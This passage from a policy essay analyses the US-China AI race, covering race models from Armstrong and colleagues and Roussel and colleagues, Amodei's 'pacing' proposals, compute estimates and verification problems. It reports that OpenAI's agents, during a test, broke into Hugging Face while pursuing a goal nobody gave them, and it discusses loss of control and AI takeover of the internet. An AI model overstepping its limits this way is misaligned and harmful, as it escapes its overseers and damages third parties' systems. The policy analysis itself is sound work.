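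Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A law could give the government a clearer power to stop a dangerous model than export rules do. Whether it also protected companies from political punishment would depend on who had to approve a shutdown, what evidence they needed and how soon a judge could review it.

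## Whether to race or slow down to keep the lead

The argument's last premise is that seeking a lead does not create a greater danger, such as uncontrollable AI or war, than the one it averts. President Trump and many members of Congress want American companies to develop AI as fast as they can. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but not so much that China passes it.

### A model of a race between AI teams

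*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

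A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The follower compares two options:

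- *Overtake.* To beat a leader with safety *s*, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ.
- *Hold back.* The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower holds back if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest level of safety that the leader can afford is therefore:

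*s* = Δ/*e*

If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be totally safe. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. They imagine the teams cutting their precautions a little at a time in response to each other until the teams reach this point.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
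| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The model supports Anthropic's view that a longer lead lets a careful developer take more precautions. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also raised the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no safer than before.

In the model, the lead that matters is over the second-placed team. In 2026 that team was usually another American company, often only weeks behind. America's lead over China therefore gives the leading company little room to slow down unless its American competitors slow down too.

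Adding teams can make the race more dangerous, and so can better information about how capable each team is. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is one half when nobody knows how capable any team is, and two thirds when everyone knows. With five teams and everyone still informed, it is five sixths. Published estimates of the gap with China might therefore encourage risk-taking, although governments could hardly make policy without them.

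The model gives no way to convert a seven-month lead into a value for Δ. It also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival. A team that feared losing control of its AI much more than losing the race would take fewer risks than the formula implies.

### Four situations for two rival states

A later model removes that last restriction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. Most of the team works at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their preprint has not gone through peer review.

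Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing slows a state down but removes the danger. *C* is the cost of a disaster compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. Depending on *C*, the gap between the states and a few other quantities, the states are in one of four situations:

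- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause, because a disaster would cost far more than racing could gain.
- *Trust*: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, but races if it expects the other to race.
- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

The preprint gives formulas for the boundaries. A state prefers to join its rival in a pause if:

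*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the safety of racing, which is 0.85. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause even while its rival races if:

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

In one case that Roussel and colleagues plot, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *B* is 1.5. If the two states are level, *q* is one half and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, and between the two thresholds the outcome depends on trust.

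In this model, however, a state with a lead long enough to give it a 95% chance of winning does better by pausing, whatever the follower does. The follower pauses too only if *C* is at least 3.9. If *C* is lower, the follower keeps racing, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 95% to 81%. But the chance of a disaster also falls, from 15% to under 3%, because the AI is dangerous only if the follower wins.

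The result depends on the assumption that pausing removes all danger. The model also allows a state that pauses to build superintelligence more slowly and carefully, so it is a better guide to slowing down than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly American polls, open letters and international summits, which are little guide to what Trump or Xi Jinping believes.

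### The case for racing

Trump has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" and insists that the United States cannot afford to lose the AI race to China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. Politicians of both parties have made similar arguments. Lawfare quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, who wants to "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. It also quotes Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats and warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Their case has four premises:

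1. The country with the best AI will gain a large economic, military and scientific advantage.
2. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
3. American restraint would therefore help China without making the world safer.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the accidents and misuse that haste might cause.

Some supporters of racing also oppose efforts to slow China. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) thinks that heavy-handed attempts are likely to backfire, and that the outcome of the race depends on how fast America can make breakthroughs and get other countries to adopt its technology. Anthropic, by contrast, wants both faster adoption of American AI and tighter controls on China.

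The second premise, that China will continue, is almost certainly true. The third is weaker, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models came out more slowly. The fourth is a judgement that a disaster would be unlikely or not very damaging. Trump dismissed the warnings without giving a reason for that judgement.

Companies also use the argument against rules that would hardly affect the race. According to Lawfare, the head of a tech trade group called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China". Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, note that almost every serious proposal to limit American AI companies meets the same objection. They argue that liability and testing rules might slow the adoption of AI in some cases, but could also speed it up by making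 hospitals and schools more willing to trust it. Such rules seem unlikely to lengthen training runs, but a limit on the compute used for research clearly could slow the development of American models.

### The case that racing defeats its purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Three dangers follow:

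- *War.* If an American project could make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack it before it succeeded.
- *Loss of control.* An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control.
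- *Concentration of power.* Whoever controlled such an AI could also overpower opponents at home, and the need for speed and secrecy would keep the public out of the decision.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, which requires a close race. The last condition is a problem for Anthropic, which wants a lead of 12 to 24 months so that the race is no longer close.

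They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers joint restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. This is the Trust situation in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues. The way out is for each side to be able to check what the other is doing.

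Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who, like Aschenbrenner, expect superintelligence to bring military dominance. The two accept that it is much weaker against someone who wants a modest lead to repair software or sell more products, and say that the United States can seek a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has long argued that talk of a race is dangerous. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that it could lead developers to neglect safety and governments to treat each other as enemies, even if no race was under way. In a later paper he calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". The trust dilemma shows how such talk could do harm. If American leaders keep saying they must win, Chinese leaders have more reason to expect them to race, and so to race themselves.

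### Whether China is racing for the same goal

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. This fits Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about cheap, widely used models and robots than about having the most capable model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American policy came to aim both at reaching artificial general intelligence first and at slowing China down, a goal behind the October 2022 chip controls.

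Some Chinese companies have the same goal as American ones. Critics of a moratorium, as Roussel and colleagues note, point to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But the Chinese government may not share Alibaba's ambitions, and a company may use the word "superintelligence" to attract customers and investors.

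The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Outsiders might not be able to detect a secret programme, although China's shortage of chips would limit it. Whatever the government's priorities, Chinese labs would still narrow the gap if American companies stopped developing new models, because these labs already try to match each new American model.

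### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because companies use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how a group of AI agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

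He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check them, without halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments.

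Amodei, quoted by Qian, writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible while the industry slows down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would do this by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing model theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

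In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to allow testing and audits
- outside evaluators would work inside their companies
- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people
- the industry would pace the frontier

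He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

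Critics disagree about whether this goes too far or not far enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. Even on what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that nobody would control the officials with the power to switch models off, and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out.

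### Whether slowing down conflicts with widening the lead

Amodei's two aims are compatible in principle, because export controls and better security slow China without speeding up American research. But the present lead is too short to provide the "extra year or two" he wants. If American companies are seven months ahead and China doesn't slow down, the companies can stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before China draws level. Either way, safety researchers gain seven months.

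The same difficulty affects his proposed law. Six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about twice the lead. They would delay progress by less, because people and older models could keep working. Still, a rule strict enough to satisfy Häggström might use up the whole lead.

Competition among American companies makes even short delays risky for a company that slows down. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the weeks before his second essay, Google released four new Gemini 4 models. If only Anthropic slows down, it risks losing its place to Google or OpenAI while the United States as a whole moves just as fast. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this problem, which explains why Amodei wants common limits for all American companies.

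The aims conflict more directly if Americans try to widen the lead by speeding up their own research. Amodei acknowledges a version of this problem. He believes a leading company can better persuade others to adopt its safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The third step of his plan is also in tension with the rest. He wants China to help slow AI while the United States keeps chips from it, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the real aim is to keep China behind.

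### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the leader can slow down without losing its lead, because its main advantage is having more compute rather than being a few months ahead in research. His proposal would slow research on new models, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while letting them continue to sell and use existing models. He assumes that slowing down would make AI safer and examines only how much it would weaken national security.

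He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers can't split all their work into parts that run at the same time. His figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

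√3.5 ≈ 1.9

On this estimate, an American lab that had used up its lead on safety could match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its compute. With twice the Chinese lab's compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and slowly pull ahead again.

The rest of the compute could run AI for companies and the armed forces. In Parrack's example, China uses half of its compute for research. If China's total is 1 and America's is 9, China has 0.5 left for other uses. The United States could match China's research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. The ratio is that high only if all American labs together use no more compute for research than China does. If three of them each used 0.5, the ratio would be 15 to 1, still a very large advantage.

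Parrack adds that a steadier pace might slow progress very little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. If more caution had prevented these problems, OpenAI might have gone just as fast overall. This argument is plausible for one company in one bad year, but it doesn't show that slower research usually gets results sooner.

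He also considers three objections:

- *China might pool its compute while American companies cannot.* If three Chinese labs of equal size combined, an American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2, and its research would be only about 8% faster. American labs would then have little room to slow down unless they also worked together.
- *Export controls might fail.* The nine-to-one advantage depends partly on keeping chips from China, which already obtains many by renting and smuggling them.
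- *The United States might lose its lead by accident.* The estimates of the gap are uncertain by months, and a secret Chinese advance might go unnoticed.

The past few years also give some reason to doubt the estimate of research speed. If American labs had been working almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown steadily, but on Epoch's index it fluctuated around an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. Chinese labs probably kept up by learning from American models. Parrack leaves this out when he compares two equally capable labs. His case for having many more copies of AI is therefore stronger than his case that American labs could easily regain a lost lead.

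### Whether Chinese labs would slow down too

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It concluded that the United States could probably keep its lead and might not need an agreement with China first. It estimated that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could no longer follow American ones.

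One way to slow down is to limit the compute that American companies use to develop models. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months of lead, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by about that much. The table starts from a 16-to-1 compute advantage, which should give a lead of 13 months without copying. How much lead remains after a cut in compute depends on whether copying always saves Chinese labs 6.5 months or always halves the lead.

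| American compute kept | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months | Lead if copying halves the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 16 to 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| half | 8 to 1 | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| a quarter | 4 to 1 | none | 3.25 months |

Even a large cut in compute would therefore not cost the whole lead at once. But the same formula implies that such cuts gain little time for safety. Halving American compute would make each new American model arrive only about 3.25 months later than it otherwise would. To delay the frontier by a full year, the companies would have to cut their compute about thirteenfold:

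2^(12/3.25) ≈ 13

That would reduce a 16-to-1 advantage to almost nothing. If the formula holds for cuts this large, compute limits can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants unless China accepts limits too.

The other way is to keep developing models but release them later. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American labs, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, the material Chinese labs can learn from will be six months older. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve or perhaps widen the true gap, although the gap between public models would look smaller. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese labs.

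AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts a slowdown in China as one benefit of American limits. An earlier essay, *America First*, made a similar argument after Moonshot released a new model in 2026, but called it speculation. No American slowdown has yet been long enough to test the argument.

The benefit of an American pause would also take time to appear. Chinese labs can still learn from the models already on sale, which may be enough to bring them close to today's American level. The gap might therefore narrow at first, but Chinese labs might then struggle to pass the best released American model because they would have no newer ones to learn from.

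Delaying releases also does nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, which is losing control of AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an OpenAI test, and customers' access to OpenAI's models played no part in the break-in. A company that holds back a model for six months can still use it to build the next one. Limits on research address that risk, while delayed release helps preserve the lead and gives defenders of computer networks a head start.

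### Whether any lead would feel long enough

Qian doubts that a longer lead would make American officials willing to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian met several people who wanted stricter export controls and action against distillation so that the United States would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. None of them could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. Qian infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better".

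On this view the obstacle is psychological. All year, measurements had put Chinese models months behind, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. When the gap in models was hard to deny, they pointed to other Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity and data. Qian argues that none of these would matter much during a slowdown. China's surveillance system collects a lot of data, for example, but developers on both sides train largely on the same mostly Western internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat don't share their data.

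If Qian is right, people can use "get ahead first" to argue against any limit on AI at any time. A lead of 12 months could shrink, so people who fear losing it would want 24. Amodei's rule has this weakness because it sets a maximum for the slowdown but doesn't specify how long a lead is enough to begin one.

Qian's explanation doesn't prove the worries are unfounded. The gap between public models might not reflect a stolen model or a secret military programme, and people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have reason to want a lead of more than seven months. But they could answer Qian by saying in advance what lead would make them accept a slowdown and how they would measure it. Anthropic has partly answered Qian by delaying its own training while the lead is still well below the 12 to 24 months it hopes for.

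### China's response and the talks with Washington

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times rejected Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint is a predictable response to a plan that would slow AI worldwide and keep the United States ahead, though a state newspaper's commentary is not the same as the government's negotiating position.

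The two governments were already preparing to talk. Before their meeting in September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The center didn't expect a treaty, but it urged both countries to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

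On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Even without limits on AI, a channel for incidents could help one government explain that an attack came from a runaway system and not from its army.

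At the end of November, Amodei praised the channel and still urged the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety. He also wanted it to maintain its export controls, which makes a wider agreement harder. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, so China would need another reason to agree, such as access to chips or its own fear of losing control of AI.

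### What an agreement would need to verify

Katzke and Futerman argue that countries have managed to verify agreements when the forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian work and was not part of the wider economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That looks doubtful after 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence are also selling models to millions of customers and use similar chips for research and sales. An agreement to limit the pace of AI would have to verify at least four things:

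- *How many chips each country has.* Estimates of the restricted Nvidia chips in China range from 25,000 in July 2025 to about two million in November 2026, so inspectors would first need a reliable count.
- *What the chips are doing.* With 10,000 chips of the kind DeepSeek used, a lab could repeat the training of its V3 model in about 12 days. Inspectors who came every few months could easily miss it, so they would need continuous records from the data centres.
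- *Whether a lab is using new models to build better ones.* This work happens on the company's own computers and leaves little trace outside. Evaluators inside the company could watch for it, but both governments would have to trust them.
- *What each side has not released.* Chinese inspectors would want to know about unreleased American models, and American ones would want to know about military projects in China.

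Each of these checks could expose secrets. An inspector who can confirm how a lab trains its models may also learn how to train a better one, and American companies already struggle to keep foreign spies out. Monitoring equipment that reports only the amount of computing would reveal less than an inspector would, but each country would have to be sure that the other could not tamper with it.

Verification would also not always be enough. In Roussel and colleagues' Trust situation, reliable checks could persuade both countries to slow down, because each wants to do so if the other does. In Preemption, both would rather race even if each could see everything the other was doing. In Subversion, the follower would still want to race while the leader paused, so the leader would have to offer it something in return for slowing down, or slow down alone.
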